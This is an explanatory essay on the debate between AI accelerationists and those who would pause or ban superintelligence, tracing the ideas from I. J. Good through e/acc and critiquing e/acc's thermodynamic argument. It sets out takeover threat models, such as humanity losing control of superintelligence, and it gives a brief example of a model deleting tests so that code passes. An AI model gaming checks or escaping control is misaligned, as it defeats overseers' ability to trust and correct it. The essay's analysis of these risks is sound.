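# Accelerate or restrict: the two camps on AI development and the existential-threat argument

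## What the two camps disagree about

Researchers, companies, investors, campaigners and governments disagree about how quickly anyone should build more capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and whether the law should restrict the builders. The dispute is older, but it became a public one after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. One camp wants AI developed as fast as possible, while the other wants to slow, pause or ban work on the most capable systems, most often because its members believe such systems could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity.

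The *accelerationist position* is that developers should build AI as fast as possible, with few or no restrictions specific to AI. Marc Andreessen, who heads the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, defended it in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. Accelerationists believe that AI will save lives and, according to Prospect magazine, conclude that people owe it to future generations to speed up the research. The *restrictive position* is that rules should slow, pause or prohibit the most capable AI, at least for a time. In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark, who heads a nonprofit called the Future of Life Institute, organised an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced systems. The restriction is meant only for those systems, and hardly anyone who signed such letters objects to, for example, a program that reads X-rays.

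Most calls for restriction rest on the idea of *existential risk*, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. This definition includes a world dictatorship that nobody could ever remove, but excludes even a terrible war if the survivors rebuilt. The feared source of the risk is *superintelligence*, AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. A chess program does not qualify, because it beats humans at only one task. Writers also use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely for AI that can do most of the work people do.

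*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. If a programmer asks a model to make some software pass its tests, and the model deletes the tests, alignment has failed in a small way. *Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which speeds up further improvement. A model that found a cheaper way to train models would be one step in this process. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is far from being one now. The existential argument is that companies may build superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it, and people might then never get control back.

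AI is already capable enough for this to bear on present decisions. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by the research group METR showing that the length of tasks models could complete on their own grew from 30 seconds in March 2023 to 15 minutes in February 2025. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or longer. AI has proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. It writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, an early and partial form of recursive self-improvement. Still, no system yet beats the best people at nearly everything.

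A year earlier, many people in Washington had drawn the opposite lesson. OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed users in August 2025, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports his remark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's reply that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Sacks's judgement about speed is now out of date, but events since then do not settle whether very capable AI would be dangerous.

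### The range of positions

Between building at full speed and banning superintelligence lie several policies that people seriously defend.

| Position | What its holders would do | Holders in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | Build as fast as possible and oppose rules specific to AI | Marc Andreessen; David Sacks |
| Regulate AI like other technology | Hold developers and users accountable for what AI does, without organising policy around superintelligence | AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit |
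| Build at a limited pace | Keep developing, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up | Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic |
| Pause | Stop training systems above a stated level of capability or computing power for a time | PauseAI, a campaign group |
| Prohibit | Ban superintelligence, at least until developers can show that it is safe | Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk; Max Tegmark |

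People move between these rows. The pause Tegmark backed in 2023 would have ended after six months, but the ban he has promoted since 2025 would last until developers could meet agreed safety standards. Zhou (2026) reports in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* that on 12 September 2026 Amodei, whose company builds frontier models, called on the industry to slow down. Writing for AlgorithmWatch in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) criticise both the people who hail AI as humanity's saviour and those who call it an existential threat, though they say they also take long-term risks seriously.

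The people who fear AI most also disagree about what to demand. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described some campaigners who wanted an immediate halt to all work on superintelligence, and others who mainly wanted people to realise that the time to act might be running out. A poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where worry about AI is common, drew far too few volunteers to measure opinion, but it shows a range of positions. A commenter on *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* reports that of 39 voters, 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26% wanted some form of pause now, 21% wanted a pause if a particular event happened or a threshold was reached, and 31% preferred other regulation. Another 5% wanted to accelerate in a safe American laboratory.

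### The labels

Most of the names for the two camps come from their opponents. The most common is *doomer*, for someone who expects catastrophe from AI. Spencer Kaplan, a Yale anthropologist who studies AI safety circles around San Francisco, says in TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism* that he has never heard anyone in those circles call themselves a doomer. In the same article, Brian Green, a technology ethicist, calls the word "a group signifier" because using it marks a person as an accelerationist. According to Obsolete, most people who are called doomers would rather be known as advocates for AI safety.

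The word "doomer" is also vague. *Some reasons to not say doomer* describes how its writer had taken the word to mean someone who puts the chance of catastrophe above about 80%, then asked around at a party and got several different definitions. The writer worries more that the label turns a revisable belief about evidence into an identity that people defend, and suggests "AI pessimist" instead, though that term has not caught on.

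eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the factions by the news agency AFP, shows how little "doomer" says about policy. Its list of doomers includes Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity, and also Amodei, who is taking a company that builds such systems towards a stock market listing. The guide's accelerationists include Andreessen, Sacks and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips on which AI runs. It puts OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon in a cautious middle, though what it describes there is largely a way of handling Washington: these companies talk about safety while trying to keep regulation light or staying on good terms with a White House that favours speed.

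*E/acc*, short for effective accelerationism, is the self-chosen name of an online movement that began in 2022 and treats faster technological growth as a moral aim. Its members call their opponents *decels*, from "decelerate". Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) listed both terms in the same month and defined a decel as someone who thinks that AI and other new technologies are moving fast enough to cause very serious problems, and that people should deliberately slow them. According to one of its sample quotations, decels still favour building new AI, but more carefully. The insult has since spread beyond AI safety. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* applied it to Donald Trump.

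The term *safetyist* is milder. In *Failing the Future*, Leicht uses it as a plain counterpart to "accelerationist" while urging the two groups to cooperate. But a participant in a discussion at Roots of Progress, a newsletter about technological progress, rejected the label and called the choice between safetyism and its opposite a false one. The participant pointed out that much of the engineering that made nuclear power safer was simply good work.

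Each camp accuses the other of bad faith. According to eNCA, accelerationists call their opponents a well-financed "cult" and a front for companies that want regulation to crush smaller rivals. Critics reply that many accelerationists are investors and founders who stand to profit from faster development. Both charges are partly true of some people, but neither helps much in deciding who is right, because an investor can be correct about the benefits of AI and a company can gain from a rule that is also needed.

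### Why two camps are too few

On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian debating series, held a debate on the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the techniques behind modern AI, spoke for it. Their opponents were Yann LeCun, who had shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports that the opponents won because audience support for the motion fell from 67% to 64%.

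The swing between the two votes means very little. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and nobody outside knows how many people answered. Von Wendt (2023) reports this in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, which openly sides with the losers but includes useful notes on the four speakers. According to these notes, Bengio and Tegmark agreed on nearly everything, while their two opponents disagreed with each other about the basic facts. LeCun thought superintelligence was possible, though some important elements were still missing, and expected engineers to make it docile. Mitchell thought it was out of reach for the foreseeable future. LeCun also objected that too much caution would lose the benefits of AI, while Mitchell objected that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms already under way.

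*The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* (2023) explains the mismatch by dividing the debate into three sides: doomers, boosters such as LeCun and Andreessen, and "realists" such as Mitchell and the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, who mainly fear what powerful people will do with AI. On almost any question, two of the groups agree against the third. Doomers and realists think AI needs more regulation, realists and boosters think existential risk deserves little attention now, and doomers and boosters expect AGI soon, which realists doubt. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) describes a similar three-way split, with commercial and national security interests in place of the boosters.

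Readers of the three-sided account quickly pointed out people who did not fit it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all said publicly that AI might destroy humanity, yet all were building it enthusiastically. One commenter argued, it seems correctly, that Altman and Yudkowsky described the danger similarly and disagreed mainly about how hard it would be to avert. Tegmark has since based his own division on that difference. In the post that *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* quotes, he separates those who want to "race to superintelligence safely", usually because they think rivals will build it anyway, from those who want nobody to race. Members of both groups signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Tegmark offered his 2025 statement against superintelligence to the heads of every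 leading American AI company, but none signed.

Amadori and colleagues sort experts by what they predict. In the *dominance* doctrine, the first state or company to build superintelligence gains such a large military and economic lead that it can easily disarm everyone else. In the *extinction* doctrine, humanity loses control of superintelligence and either dies out or permanently loses power. In the *replacement* doctrine, AI takes over much of the work people do, with good or bad results, but states, markets and the human species survive.

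The dominance and extinction doctrines share most of their reasoning. Both hold that once AI systems do AI research, progress is no longer limited by the pace of human experts, and a small lead can grow until nobody can close it. They differ on one technical assumption, which is whether the leader's own engineers can keep the system under control. People who think they can would race, because losing means subjection to whoever wins, while people who think they can't would stop everyone from racing, because it hardly matters who wins. A government that accepted neither doctrine might see a rival's drastic measures as pure provocation.

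The scheme has limits, some of which its authors concede. Yudkowsky clearly fits the extinction doctrine and LeCun the replacement doctrine, but Amodei fits none of the doctrines. He expects dramatic progress within years and has put the chance of catastrophe, including from deliberate misuse, at 10 to 25%, but he has also written an essay in which AI cures most diseases and the existing order survives. The replacement doctrine is a catch-all category that would include both a cheerful investor and a trade unionist who expects mass unemployment. The scheme's authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and at Conjecture, an AI company in London.

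People in the two camps disagree about whether AI will become very powerful, whether powerful AI would be dangerous in itself, and who should control it. Views on control don't line up neatly with views on the other two questions, so political opponents sometimes become allies. Justen notes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that Steve Bannon, the nationalist broadcaster, and Elizabeth Warren, the Democratic senator, ended up on the same side of an AI bill. Zhou argues that the talk of accelerating or pausing hides a struggle over who gets to write the rules. That struggle is real, but it cannot explain the whole disagreement, because a person who expects superintelligence to escape everyone's control has little reason to care who owns it.

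On government policy, the two camps disagree about three questions: whether the threat is real, what harm delay would do, and whether anyone could enforce a halt. Estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity range from LeCun's zero to Yudkowsky's 95% or more. On delay, a commenter in the discussion of the three-sided account, who worked on the climate, put the chance that climate change would end civilisation at about 20%. The commenter feared both AI and facing climate change without it, and could not say how to weigh the two. Many who accept the danger of AI still favour building it because they think a company or country that stopped would only give the lead to one that did not.

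## Where the two camps came from

The argument that excites one camp and frightens the other comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) imagined people using a good enough machine to design a better one. He wrote that an "explosion" would follow, and that whether it ended in Utopia or in "the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem. He thought it important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

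I. J. Good set out the argument more fully in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His argument depends on the machines getting better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find.

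In 1965, I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Accelerationists today mostly stress the last invention, while advocates of restriction stress the proviso. Good was hopeful at first, and his paper opened by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In a private note of 1998, which the writer James Barrat later quoted, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He now thought international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines from taking over.

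### The Extropians

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA symposium, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Enthusiasts adopted his word *Singularity* for that transition.

Many of them were Extropians, a group of libertarian technology enthusiasts who argued mostly on an email list. They were also transhumanists, who wanted to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. Their leader, Max More (1996), favoured "surging ahead" in *The Extropian Principles* and held that free markets made any brake on growth unnecessary. In the same passage he asked for "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", so either camp could quote him today. *A double feature on the Extropians* lists among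 the prominent members Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later wrote the best-known book on the dangers of superintelligence. More later wrote a "Proactionary Principle" against precautionary regulation, as he recalls in a comment at Roots of Progress.

In December 1998 Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued on the list about whether a superintelligence would be moral. Bostrom doubted it, because some very intelligent people are wicked and a mind can recognise what is good without wanting to do it. He wanted designers to build in strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival, and to take as many precautions as they had time for. Yudkowsky (1998), who was then 19, called this "exactly the wrong answer". He replied that designers would get the values wrong, and that a machine that enforced a clumsy definition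 of "human" might condemn people to endless misery. He thought they should program it to look for correct moral answers instead. He also believed that delay always made things worse, though how much worse depended on circumstances. Three months earlier he had written on the same list that some generation would have to choose between the Singularity and extinction, and asked, "Why push it off, even if we could?"

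### Yudkowsky's reversal

Yudkowsky grew up hearing that excessive regulation was the main threat to progress. In *Raised in Technophilia* he remembers his father saying that the present system would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. He was also in a hurry because he feared extinction. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) named nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) as the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and argued that a self-improving AI had to arrive first. He set a target of 2010 and would have preferred 2005. He wrote that supporters should oppose attempts to regulate AI, or evade the rules if they passed, and that the project might even have to move to Australia or China.

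In July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, two fellow enthusiasts. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. According to MIRI, its founders wanted smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence meant greater morality.

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky explains why he gave this up. He reconstructs an argument he had made in 1997. If life had no meaning, no action was better than any other, so that possibility could be ignored when deciding what to do. If life did have a meaning, people had failed to find it and needed a superintelligence to find it for them. Either way, they should build one. Anyone who objected that it would wipe out humanity had to mean either that wiping out humanity was right or that nothing was. He later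 saw the flaw as his unstated assumption that whatever logic could compel any mind to act would be the same thing people mean by "right".

He also changed his mind about the burden of proof. According to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), in late 2002 he looked back at his old proposals and realised what they would have done. He had noticed the problem of making AI friendly before then but had carried on, partly because a researcher who admitted not being ready to write code lost status, but mainly because he had never felt that the future could fail. He had good arguments for taking the risk, but they would not have saved anyone if he had been wrong. He decided that the only safe rule would have been to refuse to proceed until he knew "positively that the ground is safe".

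In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky now describes himself as a former accelerationist. His account of changing his mind relies on memory, which he warns is unreliable, but his emails from 1998 support it, because in them he defends the view he says he abandoned.

After his first reversal, he still wanted to build superintelligence, but safely. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the institute's official mission until 2007 as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". MIRI did not demand that everyone stop until twenty years after that reversal. It writes that it began to seek an international halt in 2023, after its leaders had lost hope that alignment research would succeed in time and had found the public more receptive than they expected.

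### Joy, Kurzweil and the artilect war

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed a halt long before MIRI did. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) dates his alarm to a 1998 conversation with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expected people to merge with intelligent machines. Joy feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because their products might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a self-replicating machine or germ can spread from a single mistake, and making one might take only knowledge, without rare materials or large factories. His remedy, quoted in *Bill Joy At TED* (Danaylov, 2010), was "relinquishment: to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous". He cited the United States' decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent.

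The Extropians were scornful. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), published on their website within weeks, accused Joy of a "public show of ignorance" about earlier work. Kurzweil was more careful. In essays from 2000 onwards and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he accepted that the dangers were real but argued that broad relinquishment would fail. He said the dangerous technologies came out of the same research as the useful ones, so only a totalitarian state could suppress them. Suppression would also drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it and nobody else would have the knowledge to build defences. He supported "fine-grained" relinquishment instead, such as a rule against building machines that could replicate in the wild.

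Kurzweil's favourite evidence was the computer virus, which defenders had contained without banning software. The comparison is weaker than he made it sound, because people can repair a computer after a virus damages it, whereas Joy was worried about accidents that nobody would survive to repair. Still, the two men held similar views on particular cases. In October 2005 they wrote jointly in the New York Times to criticise the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome.

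Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who built artificial brains, expected the disagreement to end in war. In his account, the Cosmists would want to build godlike machines called artilects, short for artificial intellects, and the Terrans would want to forbid them. A third group, the Cyborgs, would try to become artilects themselves. De Garis (1990), in *The 21st. Century Artilect*, predicted that artilects would create the main global political issue of the 21st century. Finney (1997) told the Extropians about the Cosmists and Terrans in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, and de Garis's book *The Artilect War* followed in 2005.

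In a paper summarising his book *The Artilect War*, de Garis describes how he thought the conflict would develop. Household robots would become cleverer every year until the public grew alarmed. Political parties would form around the question, then people would start assassinating company heads and sabotaging factories. The Terrans would conclude that killing a few million Cosmists was better than risking billions of lives, and that they had to strike before the artilects existed. The Cosmists would be ready, and billions of people would die late in the century.

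De Garis's forecast of the argument has held up fairly well. People are now divided over whether to build such machines. His Terrans complain that the builders gamble with other people's lives, and that nobody can predict what a machine will do if it was evolved rather than designed. Critics today say much the same about systems that companies train rather than program. His Cosmists rely on economic momentum and on rivalry between the United States and China, and both feature in today's case against restriction.

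The war de Garis predicted has not happened. He placed it in the second half of the century, so it is too early to say he was wrong, but he had little basis for the death toll, which he extrapolated from the Napoleonic wars and the two world wars. So far the people who want to forbid superintelligence mostly ask for laws and treaties, and no large party has formed on either side. De Garis also expected the builders to accept openly that their machines might replace humanity, but most accelerationists argue that the danger is small or imaginary. He did not foresee that some of the most worried people would become the leading builders, even though he was a worried builder himself. He was directing a four-year project in China to build an artificial brain while warning that the war would probably destroy his grandchildren.

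### From Warwick to e/acc

The word "accelerationism" came from philosophers, not from people who worked on AI. In the 1990s, Nick Land and a circle at the University of Warwick called the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit mixed French philosophy with science fiction and electronic music. Land took from Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari the idea that capitalism breaks up every settled way of life, and he welcomed this. In 1993 he described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". He meant that markets and machines were together building an intelligence that would no longer need people. Land never claimed this would be good for humanity. He left Warwick in 1998 and later became a theorist of the anti-democratic right.

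Benjamin Noys, a British critic of this way of thinking, gave "accelerationism" its current meaning in 2010. Three years later two young left-wing academics, Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek, claimed the word in their "#Accelerate" manifesto. They agreed with Land that nobody should try to return to a slower world. But they thought capitalism held technology back by steering it towards trivial products and quick profits, and they wanted a democratic left to plan its use. In a later book they called for full automation and a basic income. E-flux (2025), an art and theory journal, describes a "brief age of manifestos" and anti-manifestos as the quarrel spread.

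In May 2022 a newsletter introduced effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The name is a dig at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and had become a large funder of work on AI risk. A pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos announced e/acc on Twitter, and The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes the replies as a mixture of approval, criticism and bafflement. Forbes later identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google.

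E/acc's founders kept Land's picture of technology and capital as one process that drives itself, but dropped nearly all of his gloom and had no interest in Williams and Srnicek's socialism. Marc Andreessen's manifesto of October 2023 credits Land with the phrase "techno-capital machine" and lists both Land and Beff Jezos among its "patron saints". In other respects e/acc is closer to the Extropians. In 1996, shortly before Yudkowsky joined the same discussions, Max More had already combined support for free markets and the spread of intelligence into space with contempt for timidity.

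### How fear of AI helped to build it

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who commented on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, shared Yudkowsky's worry but doubted his plan. Legg expected that making AI safe would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who finished the safety work before building was unlikely to get there first. He also thought that researchers without a concrete design would miss important problems. In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The following year he called AI his "number one risk for this century".

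Some of DeepMind's early money came from the same circle. According to Timelines, the investor Peter Thiel matched donations to the Singularity Institute in the winter of 2005–06 and joined its board of advisors. DeepMind's founders sought him out at the institute's annual conference in 2010, and he became one of their first backers. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype, also supported both organisations.

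Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which alarmed Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That May he told Musk by email that stopping people from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others founded OpenAI in December as a nonprofit, so that its directors would answer to a mission of benefiting humanity rather than to shareholders.

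Dario Amodei, who led much of the work on OpenAI's early language models, had followed the subject for years. According to the Timelines chronology, he was on a 2011 phone call at the start of a long exchange between Tallinn and the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky about the Singularity Institute's work. Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly because they did not trust its leaders to put safety first, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first large investment round.

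The founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic expected somebody to build powerful AI, did not trust the company in the lead, and concluded that they should build it themselves. But each new laboratory added a competitor, which made it harder for any of them to slow down. Yudkowsky had objected in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that researchers who reasoned this way could vividly imagine losing to a rival, while killing everyone by their own mistake seemed unreal to them. Altman nevertheless wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", because he had interested many of the founders in the subject and helped DeepMind find funding.

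Sceptics doubt these motives were ever sincere. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* calls both effective altruism and e/acc a "thin philosophical veneer" over the technology industry's usual impulses. That explanation seems too simple for Legg, who stated his worry before he had a company to promote. Altman's motives are harder to judge. His email was private, which makes it less likely to have been mere publicity, but he sent it to a rich man who already feared AI and whose support he wanted.

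### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples. Almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, unless the directors resigned. Within five days Altman was back as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had removed him had left the board.

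Journalists quickly explained the affair as a battle between the two camps. Two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism, and a third, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was known for worrying about superintelligence. The Economist described a split between "doomers" and "boomers". Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board about a discovery that might threaten humanity. According to Citation Needed, the phrase "effective accelerationism" began to enter the mainstream with these events.

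Later evidence fits that account poorly. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for two days during the crisis, said at the time that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, found in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. The firm worked for OpenAI, which published only a summary, so its finding alone would not settle the question.

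But the directors' own accounts also centre on honesty. Toner said in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had concealed his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had tried to push her off the board by lying to other directors. In testimony that became public in 2025, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the directors, in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Both had fallen out with Altman, but their complaints are consistent with each other and with the board's first statement.

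Safety was an indirect factor. Toner also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. If the directors could not rely on him, they could not check whether OpenAI was being careful. OpenAI's founders had given the board the power to overrule commercial interests for that purpose, but when the directors used it, the staff and Microsoft forced them to back down in less than a week.

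## The philosophical case for accelerating AI

Most people who want AI built quickly give practical reasons, such as better medicine, profits or rivalry with China. Some accelerationists also think that speeding it up is right in principle. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the Beff Jezos account, derives a duty to accelerate from thermodynamics. Marc Andreessen relies on an economist's argument about how markets use knowledge. A few eminent AI researchers hold that machines smarter than people would be worthy heirs to humanity. These arguments are separate, and Andreessen could hardly accept the last one, because he insists that machines will always work for people.

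### The argument from thermodynamics

In July 2022 Verdon and a co-author who used the name bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Their argument uses two terms from physics. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements of atoms fit what an observer sees, and by the second law of thermodynamics the total almost never falls. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do work. Set out in order, the argument is:

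1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. Life began through this process, which the physicist Jeremy England calls dissipative adaptation.
2. Futures in which matter has become better at this are exponentially more probable than others.
3. Copying helps, because more copies use up more free energy. Evolution is therefore a special case of the process.
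4. Intelligence is a faster version of it, because it lets living things find patterns that lead them to resources.
5. Companies and states are larger organisms made of many people, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that moves resources to whichever of them are useful to civilisation.
6. Such a system adapts best when people are free to experiment and nobody controls it from the top.
7. People should therefore help the process along and let markets find uses for AI, even if intelligence eventually leaves biological bodies behind.

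The argument is attractive because a single principle seems to cover bacteria, brains and stock markets without relying on any particular culture's tastes. How much of the argument is physics depends mainly on England's work.

A bacterium often divides in two, but nobody has seen two bacteria turn back into one. *Origins of Life* (2017), a review of what physics can contribute to the subject, explains England's idea through that contrast: a process that hardly ever runs backwards must produce entropy, and the more irreversible it is, the more it must produce. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, a draft of the paper he published the following year, turned this into a lower limit on heat. In its published form the limit is:

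β⟨ΔQ⟩ + ΔS_int ≥ ln [ π(I→II) / π(II→I) ]

Here π(I→II) is the probability that one bacterium becomes two within a set time, and π(II→I) is the probability that two revert to one bacterium and its food. ⟨ΔQ⟩ is the average heat given off, β converts that heat into entropy gained by the surroundings, and ΔS_int is the change in entropy inside the system. The left side is therefore the total entropy produced. If division is a million times likelier than its reversal, total entropy must rise by at least the natural logarithm of a million, about 14 units.

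England applied this to *E. coli*. The bacterium's proteins are held together by 1.6 billion peptide bonds, each of which typically lasts about 600 years. He reasoned that the bacterium is less likely to turn back into food than all of these bonds are to break by themselves within one 20-minute division. From this he calculated that it gives off less than three times the minimum heat. He also considered a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles every hour and lasts about four years. It has to release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and experiments suggest that it releases about 10. DNA lasts far longer, so copying it at the same speed would need 16, more than the reaction can supply.

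Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, derived the limit again from different assumptions and found that it rested on "serious physical ideas", though he thought England's discussion of biology needed more scrutiny. But the limit is only the minimum heat that replication must produce. It does not show that replication will happen, still less that the replicators producing the most heat will win. England was impressed by how little heat *E. coli* wasted, which is an odd starting point for a philosophy that says the universe favors whatever produces more entropy.

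The word "exponentially" in step 2 comes from a real equation, but Verdon and bayeslord misapply it. The equation compares the probability of a change with the probability of the same change in reverse. It doesn't give the relative probability of two different futures, which also depends on how easily each can be reached from the present. Hydrogen and oxygen would produce a great deal of entropy by combining into water, yet a mixture can sit in a flask at room temperature almost indefinitely if nobody lights it. The second law gives the direction of change but not its speed, so it can't be used to work out how fast AI should arrive.

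Even the link between heat and growth may be weaker than England thought. He wrote it as Δs ≥ ln(g/δ), where Δs is the entropy produced by making one copy, g is the rate at which each replicator copies itself and δ is the rate at which each one decays into its original ingredients. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that nothing can have both rates fixed without breaking the laws of thermodynamics. Real bacteria die in ways other than this decay, and no universal law connects those ways with copying. With their actual death rate, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, the formula gives a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy for a division that produces about 330 billion, which is true but too low to be useful. Kolchinsky accepts the general theory and objects only to this use of it.

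Dissipative adaptation itself is England's later, more speculative hypothesis about matter continually driven by an outside force. It might explain something about the origin of life. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) endorses the movement but suggests that explaining life and consciousness will probably require new physics.

### From what happens to what is good

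Even if steps 1 to 6 were all true, step 7 would not follow, for a reason David Hume gave in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume noticed that writers on morals moved from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the change. A conclusion about what people should do needs a premise about what is good. Verdon and bayeslord come closest to supplying one when they write that effective accelerationism aims to follow the "will of the universe". A reader of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil.

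England's work does not support the idea of such a will. He wrote that physics cannot attribute more agency to the atoms of a bacterium than to the atoms of the sugar it eats, and that copies exist only once an observer has decided what counts as a copy. The *Notes* also change their measure, starting with matter that turns free energy into entropy and ending with civilisations that turn it into "utility". A forest fire turns free energy into entropy very well, so preferring a city to a fire requires some account of what makes energy well used, and thermodynamics cannot determine that.

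In July 2026, on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold, Verdon defended measuring progress by how much free energy a civilisation captures and how long it lasts, which anyone can check. He said that pleasure and pain are noisy signals of whether a creature will survive, so a morality based on them leads to drugs, slot machines and TikTok. He compared critics who find this standard inhuman to people who shouted at Galileo for removing the Earth from the centre of the universe.

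But Galileo corrected a factual mistake about where the planets are. A measure isn't a better guide to what matters just because it is more general, and counting carbon atoms would be just as objective. Verdon is also inconsistent in applying his measure. He dismissed suffering because it is not a concept in physics, then urged people to avoid "unnecessary suffering" on the way to the future.

His better reply is "accelerate or die". Anyone who cares about a family, a country, the human species or anything else needs it to survive. The world keeps changing, and whatever stands still loses to whatever adapts. This version avoids Hume's objection because it starts from what people already want, without appealing to any purpose in the universe. The argument becomes a forecast, which could be right about companies or countries that compete freely. It would fail if the competitors could agree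 to slow down together, or if the race itself killed them.

It also has a drawback, which Verdon states clearly. Things have to change to stay fit and survive, but if they change very quickly they stop resembling what they were. People who accelerate in order to preserve humanity therefore have to ask whether the survivor will still have the qualities they wanted to save. Nick Bostrom raised this problem in a 2004 essay, "The Future of Human Evolution". He imagined competition favouring minds that do nothing except work, until play, friendship and perhaps consciousness disappeared because they gave no competitive advantage. Natural selection produced both human love and malaria, and both count as successes if the test is whether they spread.

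### Markets and knowledge

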